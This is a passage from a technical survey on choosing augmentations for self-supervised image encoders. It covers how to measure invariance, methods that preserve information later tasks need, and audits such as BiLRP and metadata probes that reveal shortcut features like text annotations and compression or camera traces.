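People who train encoders for science or medicine usually have far fewer images than the developers of DINOv3, and little evidence about which augmentations to use. *DINO-MX* (2025), which presents a software framework for self-supervised training, notes that most developers of medical encoders use whatever augmentations come with their software and publish little about the alternatives. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) describes a DINO encoder for cell images that still uses crops, flips, brightness and contrast jitter, occasional blur and solarisation. Solarisation was one of the augmentations that worsened DINOv2's results on Kazimi and Sandfeld's microscope images, though this combination may still work well for cells.

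Kazimi and Sandfeld also found that realistic augmentations can do harm. Accuracy fell when they simulated only missing scan lines, or only the bright streaks caused by electric charge on a sample. Combining these augmentations with brightness changes recovered most of the lost accuracy.

*Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) reports that the standard augmentations only partly suited BYOL when it was tested on images of radio galaxies. Removing crops lowered accuracy the most, and removing colour jitter, which imitates natural differences in brightness, also lowered it. Removing rotation helped slightly, perhaps because direction carries information about a galaxy's shape. The paper also describes views made by a generative network that redraws each galaxy with small variations. These views couldn't replace the standard augmentations, but when the two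 were combined, removing colour jitter slightly improved linear-probe results, apparently because the generated views already supplied enough variation in brightness.

Using a large general-purpose encoder avoids having to choose augmentations, but it doesn't always give the best accuracy. Balestriero and LeCun trained LeJEPA directly on galaxy images and compared it with small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 trained on ordinary images. With one labelled image per class, their best LeJEPA encoder reached 31.1%, against 30.2% for DINOv3. The difference is small, but it suggests that training on a small specialised dataset can be worthwhile. In that case, the evidence from small datasets applies again.

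### Making the decision

The choice depends on the training objective as well as on the amount of data:

| Situation | Where to start | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Around a million ordinary photographs, or many passes | The full standard set, with independent colour changes | Stronger crops if training will be long |
| A hundred million images or more, with an image-level loss and masking | The standard set | Shared colour changes, then crops alone |
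| A loss that matches visible patches | Independent colour changes, whatever the size of the dataset | Milder colour changes if tasks need colour |
| Images from a scientific or medical instrument | Crops and changes that imitate the instrument's own variation | The standard set, adding or removing one change at a time |

The standard set is still the sensible starting point in the second row because it adds little overhead and was slightly more accurate. Crops alone become attractive when nobody knows which changes are harmless, or when one encoder has to serve both tasks that depend on colour and tasks that don't.

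The comparison should use the intended model size and, as far as the budget allows, the intended number of passes. It should also include the kind of task the encoder will serve. In Sunagad and colleagues' tests with fixed-size crops, classification was best when each crop covered 40% of the image, while matching points and labelling regions were best at 60–72%. Choosing crops by ImageNet accuracy alone would have given a worse encoder for the other two tasks.

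Two encoders with equal accuracy may not be equally sensitive to shortcuts. Changing the colours of each view independently tends to weaken the trace that a camera leaves in its photographs, whereas making the same change to both views, or none, leaves the trace much the same in both. ImageNet accuracy would barely reveal the difference, because knowing which camera took a photograph does little to help identify what it shows. The difference could matter a great deal in a wildlife survey where one camera took most of the pictures of a rare species. Before dropping colour changes to simplify training, a team should compare the encoders on pictures of that species from other cameras.

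## Measuring invariance and keeping information that tasks need

To find out which changes an encoder ignores, researchers have to change a known property of the input and measure how the representation changes. Accuracy on one task isn't enough, because two encoders can classify ImageNet equally well even if one has lost most colour information and the other most position information.

### Why raw similarity misleads

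The simplest measure of invariance is the average cosine similarity between the representations of an image and an altered copy. A perfectly invariant encoder scores 1, but so does a collapsed encoder, which maps every image to the same representation.

Milder versions of this problem are easy to miss. If an encoder turns a dog photograph into $(1, 0)$ and a greener copy into $(0, 1)$, their cosine similarity is 0. If the encoder also outputs a third number that is always 3, the representations become $(1, 0, 3)$ and $(0, 1, 3)$, and their similarity rises to $9/10 = 0.9$, even though the third number contains no information about the photographs.

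Comparing the score with the similarity between different images corrects for this. Let $\bar{s}$ be the average similarity between copies of the same image, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the similarity between different images. The normalised score is

$$\frac{\bar{s} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Two invented encoders show the difference it makes:

| Encoder | Copies of one image | Different images (mean) | Different images (standard deviation) | Normalised score |
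|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with all outputs close together | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| B, with outputs spread out | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 4.0 |

Encoder A has the higher raw score, but in its representations an altered copy is barely more similar to its original than a photograph of something else is. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) report that both scores fell slightly for DINOv2 when the views of an image received the same colour changes, from 0.69 to 0.64 raw and from 2.69 to 2.62 normalised.

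Some normalisations don't solve the problem. *Exploring Data Augmentations on Self-/Semi-/Fully- Supervised Pre-trained Models* (2023) divides the similarity between a view and its original by the original's similarity to itself. If all representations have length 1, the divisor is 1, so encoder A still scores 0.95.

In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson and Gouk (2021) correct the representations before comparing them. They subtract the average representation, which would remove the constant 3 in the example, and rescale the result so that every direction varies equally. They also test an untrained network as a baseline. When they converted images to grey, a standard contrastive encoder scored 0.96, but the untrained network already scored 0.81. For changes in brightness, the encoder scored 0.77 and the untrained network only 0.17, so training had a much larger effect.

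### Predicting the transformation

Similarity measures how far a representation moves, but not whether it still records what changed. If one of 2,048 numbers recorded an image's rotation and the rest ignored it, the similarity between rotated copies could be close to 1 even though a linear probe could read the rotation exactly. The second kind of test therefore trains a probe to predict the transformation, as Chen and colleagues did with rotation. The two tests are most informative together:

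| Normalised similarity | Probe | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | Near chance | The encoder ignores the change |
| High | Accurate | A small but consistent trace remains |
| Low | Accurate | The encoder records the change strongly |
| Low | Near chance | The representation changes irregularly, or the probe is too simple |

### Better with hidden parts, worse with new examples

In *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020) measured invariance to changes that matter for recognising objects. They used video frames of partly hidden objects, photographs of 1,000 objects from different viewpoints and in different lighting, and photographs of different objects from the same category.

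They score each output number separately. A number "fires" when it passes a threshold, which they set so that it fires on the same share of all images as one class makes up, or 10% with ten equally common classes. A number that fires on 80% of the altered chair images fires eight times as often for chairs as overall. The maximum is ten times, so it scores 80%. A number that is high for every image can't score well, because the threshold limits how often it fires. The table averages the ten best numbers for each class. PIRL is a contrastive method that also cuts crops into a grid of nine tiles.

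| Change | Trained on labels (%) | MoCo v2 (%) | PIRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the object hidden | 80.9 | 84.2 | 84.5 |
| Viewpoint | 89.5 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| Direction of the light | 94.6 | 90.3 | 87.7 |
| Colour of the light | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Different object of the same category | 66.1 | 62.5 | 53.0 |

The contrastive encoders were ahead only when part of the object was hidden. Purushwalkam and Gupta attribute this to cropping, since matching a dog's head to the whole dog is similar to recognising a dog that is partly behind a fence. The encoders were weak on different objects of the same category because the contrastive loss treats every other dog photograph as a negative. This rewards the encoder for telling dogs apart, whereas training with labels rewards it for grouping them.

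The viewpoint result depends on the measure. Ericsson and Gouk used the same turntable photographs and found the opposite order, with a similarity of 0.77 for MoCo v2 and 0.64 for a network trained on labels. Their score covers the whole representation, while Purushwalkam and Gupta's covers only the dimensions that best distinguish each class. A contrastive encoder's representation may therefore change less overall when an object turns, yet have fewer individual dimensions that identify the object from every side.

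### Why cropping needs photographs of single objects

Purushwalkam and Gupta suspected that cropping works well on ImageNet because most of its photographs show one object near the centre. Two crops of a dog photograph, for example, usually both show part of the dog. In a photograph of a living room, one crop might show a couch and the other a refrigerator, and training would pull their representations together.

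To test this, they trained separate MoCo v2 encoders on about 118,000 everyday scenes from COCO, on the same number of single objects cut out of COCO scenes, and on a tenth of ImageNet. They tested each encoder on whole photographs from another collection, Pascal, and on single objects cut out of those photographs. The scores are mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images containing an object above images without it.

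| Training images | Whole photographs | Single objects |
|---|---|---|
| COCO scenes | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Objects cut out of COCO scenes | 59.6 | 75.3 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 62.3 | 73.9 |

The encoder trained on scenes did best on whole photographs, where the surroundings and other objects give clues, and worst on single objects, where it had to recognise the object itself. An encoder trained on cut-out objects could have an advantage when the test images are also cut out, so Purushwalkam and Gupta tested both COCO encoders on telling tables from chairs in whole photographs that contained only one of the two. The encoder trained on objects still did better, by 74.9 to 73.6. The evidence supports their explanation, though the effect is modest.

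They also tried to improve viewpoint invariance by taking views from video, where objects turn and deform naturally. Pairing frames at least 40 frames apart raised the viewpoint score from 81.6% to 83.9%, but slightly lowered the scores for hidden parts and for different objects of the same category. Adding pairs that tracked the same region across frames raised the viewpoint score to 85.0% and the score for different objects from 43.8% to 48.8%. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 30.3% to 36.5%. This method needs video, a program that proposes regions to track, and a second contrastive loss.

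### From artificial changes to real ones

Jittering an image's colours differs from photographing an object under a different lamp. Ericsson and Gouk tested whether artificial augmentations teach invariance to real changes by training three MoCo v2 encoders on ImageNet, one with the standard augmentations, one with only crops and flips, and one with only colour jitter, greyscale and blur. The table gives each encoder's corrected similarity between photographs of the same thing under different conditions.

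| Real change | Untrained | Standard set | Crops and flips | Colour and blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose of an object | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Viewpoint | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Position of a spotlight | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Colour of the light on a texture | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Exposure | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Blur | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Learned invariances largely carried over to real changes of the same kind. Crops and flips helped with pose and viewpoint, while colour changes and blur helped with exposure and the colour of the light. The spotlight was an exception, which makes sense because the room was dark, so moving the spotlight hid some parts of the object and revealed others, much as cropping does. In the blur row, training with only crops and flips made the encoder more sensitive to blur than it was with random weights, which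 is why the untrained baseline matters.

Probes showed a similar pattern. On the rendered Causal3DIdent images, the encoder trained with crops and flips predicted the spotlight's colour with an $R^2$ of 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the one trained with colour changes and blur. For object rotation, the average $R^2$ was 0.65 for the first encoder and 0.81 for the second. Both encoders retained some information about the properties their augmentations changed.

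### Tasks that need opposite invariances

Ericsson and Gouk then tested the frozen encoders on ordinary tasks. Flowers and Caltech101 are object-classification tasks, scored by accuracy from 0 to 1. The other three tasks are to predict the positions of facial features or body joints, scored by $R^2$. The last two rows show results for the outputs of several encoders joined into one longer representation.

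| Encoder | Flowers | Caltech101 | Faces (300W) | Faces (CelebA) | Body pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Standard set | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Crops and flips | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Colour and blur | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| All three joined | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Three standard encoders joined | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

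Flowers and the 300W faces need nearly opposite encoders. The encoder trained with colour changes and blur gave the best result on the faces but did no better than random weights on flowers, while the one trained with crops and flips did well on flowers but worse than random weights on the faces. The first encoder's poor flower result may partly reflect the general weakness of training without crops, since it also did poorly on Caltech101. The pattern is less clear for body pose, where the standard set of augmentations beat both specialised encoders.

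Joining specialised encoders is the simplest remedy, but it triples the compute needed for training and for processing each image, and makes the representation three times as long. Joining three standard encoders takes the same compute and did about as well on every task except the 300W faces, so the evidence for using specialised encoders comes mainly from that task.

### Invariance in the encoder or in the discarded head

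The projection head can discard information that the encoder keeps, as it did with rotation in SimCLR. The layer at which someone measures invariance can therefore matter as much as the method they use.

Zhang and Ma (2022), in *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning*, encouraged this division of labour by giving the head the colour-jitter settings used for each view. The head can then compensate for the colour shifts, so training puts less pressure on the encoder to discard colour. They trained a classifier to predict, on a ten-level scale, how differently two views had been recoloured. The classifier was right 25.0% of the time from an ordinary encoder's output, compared with 10% for guessing. When the head had the settings, accuracy was 65.3% from the encoder's output and only 12.1% from the head's.

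A test on the head would therefore have suggested that training had removed almost all information about the colour shift, when the encoder still held plenty of it. Tests of an encoder, including tests for camera metadata, should probe the layer that later tasks will use. The information that the encoder keeps can help when a flower classifier needs colour, but the encoder may also keep unwanted information about an augmentation even if the training loss is low.

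### A separate space for each augmentation

The other remedies try to keep the information in a single encoder. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, put several projection heads on it. Suppose the augmentations are rotation and colour jitter. The method makes four views of each photograph:

1. A reference view.
2. A view with a new rotation and new colours.
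3. A view with the reference's rotation but new colours.
4. A view with the reference's colours but a new rotation.

A general head has to match the reference to view 2, so it learns to ignore changes in both rotation and colour. A rotation head has to match the reference to view 3, with views 2 and 4 as negatives. These negatives show the same dog as the reference, so the head can reject them only by detecting rotation. A colour head is trained the same way, but with view 4 as the match. All three heads use the output of the same encoder, so the encoder has to keep information about both rotation and colour.

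The researchers trained on 100 ImageNet classes and used linear probes to predict both the rotation and the class:

| Training | Rotation accuracy (%) | Class accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 without rotation | 61.1 | 81.0 |
| MoCo v2, rotating each view separately | 43.3 | 79.4 |
| MoCo v2, rotating both views equally | 45.5 | 78.1 |
| Separate spaces, with rotation | 65.2 | 80.2 |

Rotating both views by the same amount removes the pressure to ignore rotation, but it recovered little of the lost information. The encoder kept information about rotation only when it was trained with a loss that favored keeping it.

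On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal species, accuracy rose from 36.2% with ordinary MoCo v2 to 46.1% with separate spaces for colour and rotation and the heads' features joined. Much of this gain came from the additional augmentations and heads. When MoCo v2 also had them, and both methods included texture changes, MoCo v2 reached 43.4%, compared with 45.9% for the method with separate spaces.

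Each protected augmentation requires another view and another head. The additional views pass only through MoCo's slow-moving encoder, which needs no gradients, so the extra memory and computation are modest. Keeping more information can make a classifier less robust. When the augmentations were the same and the heads were not joined, accuracy on corrupted images was 45.4% with separate spaces and 47.4% without them.

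### Predicting the augmentation settings

AugSelf rewards the encoder for keeping information more directly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, add a small network that receives the encoder's representations of both views and predicts how their augmentation settings differ. For example, it might have to predict how far apart two crops were and how much brighter one view is. The total loss is

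$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{agreement}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{settings}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of the second task. The projection head still learns to ignore the augmentations, but the encoder has to keep enough information to predict them.

AugSelf also helped SimSiam, a relative of BYOL without the slow-moving average. It raised flower accuracy from 59.2% to 72.2% for a small network trained on small images, and from 88.1% to 90.7% for a larger network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Across SimSiam and MoCo v2, AugSelf improved 20 of 22 results. The supplement to the AugSelf paper shows that, for the small network, predicting colour settings helped more on flowers than predicting crop settings. Predicting only colour settings gave 71.1%, while predicting only crop settings gave 62.1%.

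The supplement also reports the similarity between original and augmented images after the projection head. For SimCLR it was 0.938 without AugSelf and 0.939 with it, so the head's invariance appears unchanged. But these raw similarities wouldn't show whether different images had moved closer together.

AugSelf needs only a small prediction network and a record of the augmentation settings. Results varied little when the researchers halved or doubled $\lambda$. But in a later test with a vision transformer trained on all of ImageNet, AugSelf lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 67.6%.

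### Different invariances at different depths

Besides giving the head the colour settings, Zhang and Ma spread the invariances over the encoder's layers. They divided a ResNet into four stages, each ending in a contrastive loss. The first loss uses views that differ in cropping and colour jitter. The second adds greyscale, the third blur and the fourth flips. The whole encoder therefore learns invariance to colour jitter, while only the last stage's loss trains for invariance to flips.

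With SimSiam and a ResNet-50, the two changes together barely affected ImageNet accuracy (69.9% to 70.1%) but raised iNaturalist accuracy from 32.1% to 38.1%. In tests with a smaller network on 100 ImageNet classes, the way augmentations were arranged across the losses mattered. Accuracy was 63.9% for ordinary SimSiam, 64.0% with four losses that all used the same augmentations, and 67.1% with the staged version. Introducing colour jitter last instead of first reduced the staged version's accuracy to 64.5%.

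Staging also made rotation less harmful when it was added only at the last stage. Adding rotation to ordinary SimSiam cut accuracy from 63.9% to 61.3%. In the staged version, it cut accuracy from 67.1% to 66.2% when added only at the last stage, but to 60.9% when added from the first stage.

The method needs eight views per image instead of two, plus extra layers and heads during training, though views for the earlier losses don't have to pass through the whole encoder. Someone also has to rank the augmentations by importance, and the best order for ImageNet may not suit other images.

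### Choosing the invariance after training

ContextSSL postpones the choice of invariances until someone uses the encoder. *In-Context Symmetries* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a transformer that reads a set of examples before it processes a new image. Each example contains an image, the settings of a transformation and the transformed image. If the examples include rotation settings but no colour settings, the output should record rotation and ignore colour. Examples with only colour settings should have the opposite effect, without retraining.

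Gupta and colleagues tested this on rendered objects, with up to 126 examples as context. The table gives $R^2$ for predicting each transformation.

| Method and context | Rotation | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| ContextSSL, no examples | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| ContextSSL, rotation examples | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| ContextSSL, colour examples | 0.34 | 0.99 |

The switch worked well for colour but only partly for rotation, which the probe could still predict to some extent after colour examples. It was also incomplete on CIFAR-10, where cropping examples lowered the score for predicting blur only from 0.92 to 0.69.

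ContextSSL classified objects in the rendered images less accurately than SimCLR (80.4% against 85.3%). The transformer may account for much of the gap, because SimCLR's accuracy fell to 81.0% when the researchers gave it the same transformer and context. ContextSSL also introduced a new shortcut, because each image came with a different context and the model could match views by recognising that context. Hiding a random 90% of the earlier examples worked best against this. Training also needed a second network to predict the transformations, since without it the model ignored the settings and became invariant to everything. The published tests cover only rendered objects and small photographs, so it is unclear whether the method would work at the scale of DINOv2.

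### Keeping geometry in the middle of the network

In *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) leave the final representation invariant and encourage equivariance in an earlier layer. The early layers of a vision transformer hold one list of numbers for each image patch, arranged in the same grid as the patches. If the image turns by 90 degrees, an equivariant layer's grid should turn with it.

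For part of each batch, the method replaces cropping with stretching, flips and 90-degree rotations. It takes the third layer's grid for one view and applies the transformation that would line it up with the other view. A contrastive loss then matches the corresponding patches, using patches from other images as negatives. The equivariance is "soft" because the loss encourages it without guaranteeing it.

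With MoCo v3, a version of MoCo for vision transformers, ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.4% to 69.3%. Changing the batches without adding the new loss gave 68.8%, so the new loss accounts for a little over half of the gain. Object detection with a frozen encoder, which depends more on position, improved by 1.7 points of mean average precision. The choice of layer mattered:

| Layer with the equivariance loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Rotation equivariance of the final layer |
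|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 0.80 |
| 3 of 12 | 69.3 | 0.84 |
| 9 of 12 | 68.7 | 0.89 |
| 12 of 12 | 68.2 | 0.92 |

Moving the loss closer to the output made the final representation more equivariant but less accurate on ImageNet. The same trade-off may explain why AugSelf lowered accuracy in this set-up. Moving AugSelf's prediction task from the last layer to the third raised accuracy from 67.6% to 68.2%, recovering most of the drop from the 68.4% reached without AugSelf.

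Soft equivariance adds less than 1% to the training computation and needs no additional views, so it takes the least computation of these methods to try on a vision transformer. However, it applies only to reversible changes with a known effect on the grid of patches, which excludes colour jitter. The method still recolours the two views independently while matching their patches, so it does not train the encoder to keep the colour information that a flower classifier needs.

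## Testing an encoder for shortcuts before it is used

Invariance tests measure how an encoder responds to changes the tester chose, so they can miss a shortcut based on a feature nobody listed. Such a shortcut can also raise accuracy on the usual test images, because they often contain the same feature. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small, unintended changes in its handler's expression and posture. A shortcut in an encoder can do more damage than one in a single classifier, because every classifier built on the encoder may inherit it.

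### Explaining why two images get similar representations

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) built a COVID-19 classifier as a team short of data might have done early in the pandemic. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none of which showed COVID-19, with 535 from a GitHub collection, 342 of which showed it. They used PubMedCLIP as the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its frozen representations. PubMedCLIP is a medical version of CLIP, a contrastive model that OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions.

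The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on scans with and without COVID-19, was 88.6%. It got every NIH test scan right, but all the NIH scans were negative, so it could get them right just by recognising where they came from. It wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 GitHub scans that didn't show it. That is 40%, but with so few scans the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%.

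Splitting the results by source reveals this problem only if someone has recorded the sources. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore also used BiLRP, which shows which parts of two images make their representations similar. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from one output number and divides it among the neurons that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. LRP repeats this layer by layer until every part of the image has a share. BiLRP has three steps:

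1. Measure the similarity of two images by multiplying their matching output numbers and adding the products.
2. Use LRP to divide each output number among the regions of its image.
3. For each output number, multiply every region's share in the first image by every region's share in the second, then add up the results over all the output numbers.

In symbols, with $\Phi_k$ for the encoder's $k$-th output and $\otimes$ for the multiplication of every share by every other,

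$$\text{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

Suppose an encoder has two outputs and each scan has two regions, a printed label and the lungs. For scan A, the first output is 3 (2 from the label and 1 from the lungs) and the second is 1 (all from the lungs). For scan B, the first output is 2 (all from the label) and the second is 1 (all from the lungs). The similarity is $3 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 7$, and BiLRP divides it like this:

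| | Label in scan B | Lungs in scan B |
|---|---|---|
| Label in scan A | 4 | 0 |
| Lungs in scan A | 2 | 1 |

The two labels account for 4 of the 7, while the two lungs account for only 1. For real images, the software draws lines between the patches with the largest contributions.

When Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to pairs of scans showing COVID-19, the lines mostly joined text and other annotations, not lungs. LRP showed that the finished classifier also relied on annotations and treated those in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID-19. The negative scans from GitHub had different annotations from the NIH scans, which would explain the false alarms. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, published by the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, reports that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP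 and that the study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

### People instead of fish

Kauffmann and colleagues examined CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins on ImageNet photographs of eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks partly by a text logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched them by the truck itself. Many of the fish photographs show a person holding the fish, and all three encoders matched these photographs by the people in them. CLIP responded mainly to faces and the other two to bodies.

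Explaining a few pairs doesn't show how much a shortcut affects accuracy, so the researchers trained linear classifiers on each encoder and changed the test images. They added the logo to every truck image. For the fish, they kept only photographs with people and reweighted the classes so that a person's presence no longer helped predict the species. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | All fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
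|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The logo caused CLIP to misclassify trucks. With the logo on every truck, 55.1% of CLIP's errors were trucks classified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders.

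The fish results are harder to interpret, since only Barlow Twins did worse on photographs with people than on those without. The kinds of mistake are better evidence. On the photographs with people, more than 70% of SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' errors assigned the fish to one of the six classes that most often include people, compared with 55.4% of errors for the network trained on labels.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' focus on people to cropping. A person in the middle of a photograph appears in many of its crops, so the encoder can match them by the person alone and neglect the fish, which is a case of feature suppression. A logo in the corner is missing from many crops, which may be why both encoders ignored it. But the researchers did not retrain any encoders with different crops, so they haven't tested this explanation. For CLIP, their explanation is that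 text and faces often help to match an image with its caption.

Deleting the feature maps that responded most to text in an early layer of CLIP removed one of these shortcuts without retraining. With 10 maps deleted, accuracy was 85.0% on trucks both with and without the logo. Deleting 20 lowered both figures to 81.2%, so the number of deleted maps needs tuning.

BiLRP shows which regions matter, but a person still has to judge why they matter and whether they should. A line between two pairs of lungs could reflect disease or noise from a particular scanner. Traces of image processing are especially hard to spot with BiLRP because they can cover the whole picture. For example, PatchCore, a detector of manufacturing defects that uses features from a pretrained network, had an $F_1$ score of 0.92 on five kinds of product. When Kauffmann and colleagues switched to better resizing software, which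 left less noise in the images, the score fell to 0.85. Blurring the images in both training and testing raised it to 0.96.

### Setting metadata against meaning

A second kind of audit looks directly for these traces of image processing and cameras. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. Of these, 24 were vision-language encoders such as CLIP, 11 were trained on labels, and 12 were self-supervised, including DINOv2 and MoCo v3.

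They first compressed, sharpened or resized ImageNet photographs in several ways and trained a linear probe to predict which setting they had used. The best vision-language encoders gave over 80% accuracy on each of the three tasks, compared with 17% for guessing on compression and 33% on the other two. The self-supervised encoders generally gave the lowest accuracy.

Camera probes need more care because people photograph different things with different cameras, so a probe could identify the camera from the subject. Ramos and colleagues therefore blanked out the central 95% of each photograph and put different photographers in the training and test sets. With every vision-language encoder, the probe still identified the correct manufacturer out of nine from the remaining border more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Accuracy passed 30% with some vision-language encoders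 but with no self-supervised encoder.

A probe shows that a trace is present, but not that it affects anything. To find out, Ramos and colleagues classified each test image by its nearest neighbours and set compression against meaning. If the test image is a dog, the two main conditions are:

- **Positives-same:** the other dogs have the same compression as the test image, and everything else has a different one.
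- **Negatives-same:** the other dogs have a different compression from the test image, and everything else has the same one.

If compression doesn't affect the representation, accuracy is equal in both conditions. Suppose instead that the dog's similarity is 0.80 to other dogs and 0.75 to cats, and that matching compression adds 0.10:

| Which training images match the test image's compression | Similarity to dogs | Similarity to cats | Prediction |
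|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.85 | Dog |
| None | 0.80 | 0.75 | Dog |
| Dogs only (positives-same) | 0.90 | 0.75 | Dog |
| Cats only (negatives-same) | 0.80 | 0.85 | Cat |

The second row resembles an ordinary robustness test, which trains on one kind of image and tests on another. It misses the problem because the change lowers every similarity equally. Ramos and colleagues found this pattern in real encoders. When every training image was compressed differently from the test image, accuracy usually fell only slightly, but some encoders had a large gap between positives-same and negatives-same. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Vision-language encoders were the most sensitive and self-supervised encoders the least.

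Nobody can change which camera took a photograph afterwards, so the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find the matching photograph from the other camera among many distractors. Encoders did worse when the distractors came from the same type of camera as the given photograph, and one fell from near-perfect results to below 85%.

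These comparisons can't establish why the families differ, because the families were trained with different images, objectives and augmentations. Ramos and colleagues therefore trained a vision-language encoder on the same images with and without colour jitter, greyscale and blur. The augmentations greatly reduced both the traces of processing and their effect on classification, but reduced camera traces less consistently. Augmentation is probably not the only cause, because SigLIP, another vision-language model, holds less information about compression even though it was trained without strong augmentations.

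### Changing the correlation on purpose

Training data may also create the sensitivity. If photographs of one class tend to have similar compression, a network can use compression to predict the class. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this by assigning each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings. They compressed a chosen share of each class's images with its assigned setting and the rest with random settings, then trained a ResNet-50 on the class labels.

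When compression was unrelated to class, a probe could barely predict compression from the representation. As the two became more correlated, the probe predicted compression more accurately, and compression interfered more with classification. The network also retained more information about resizing, camera manufacturer and lens aperture, although the researchers had not correlated any of these with class. The network seems to have become more sensitive to fine pixel detail in general.

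Strong correlations lowered accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images with the same correlations. A team that takes its training and test images from the same source could therefore pick the encoder with the worse shortcut.

Captions can have the same effect as labels. Stojnić and colleagues took images with camera data from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Photographs of football, for example, tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The researchers then built three sets of 6.4 million images, in which the topic predicted camera settings better than, as well as, or worse than it did in the full collection, and trained a CLIP-style encoder on each. The stronger correlation made camera settings interfere more and lowered classification accuracy. Probes gave less conclusive results,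 so a probe alone isn't enough to judge the risk.

Each experiment kept the architecture and objective fixed, so the results are better evidence about causes than a comparison of released models. But these encoders were trained with labels or captions. An encoder trained on two views of one image uses neither, and compression or camera traces can help it even if they are unrelated to the subject, because both views come from the same file. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that this is why DINO and DINOv2 are less sensitive to metadata but not fully invariant to it, though they didn't train a two-view encoder to check.

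### Two ways to reduce the traces

Stojnić and colleagues tested two remedies. One adds colour jitter, greyscale and blur during training. The other leaves the encoder frozen and adds a linear layer after it. To train this layer, they recompress images with known settings and repeat two steps ten times:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the compression setting from the layer's output.
2. Freeze that classifier and adjust the layer so that the classifier's predictions become as uncertain as possible. At the same time, push apart images that share a setting and keep each output close to the original representation.

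They tried both remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet labels. In the table, the compression and resizing gaps are the differences in accuracy between positives-same and negatives-same. The camera gap is the difference between the two kinds of distractor. All three are in percentage points.

| Remedy | Compression identified (%) | Manufacturer identified (%) | Classification accuracy (%) | Compression gap | Resizing gap | Camera gap |
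|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 23.8 | 78.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Augmentations | 30.7 | 21.4 | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Linear layer | 31.2 | 19.4 | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7 | 18.9 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Each remedy roughly halved most of the gaps and lowered accuracy by about one point. The linear layer also reduced sensitivity to resizing and cameras, although it was trained only on compression. It is the obvious choice for someone who has downloaded an encoder and can't retrain it.

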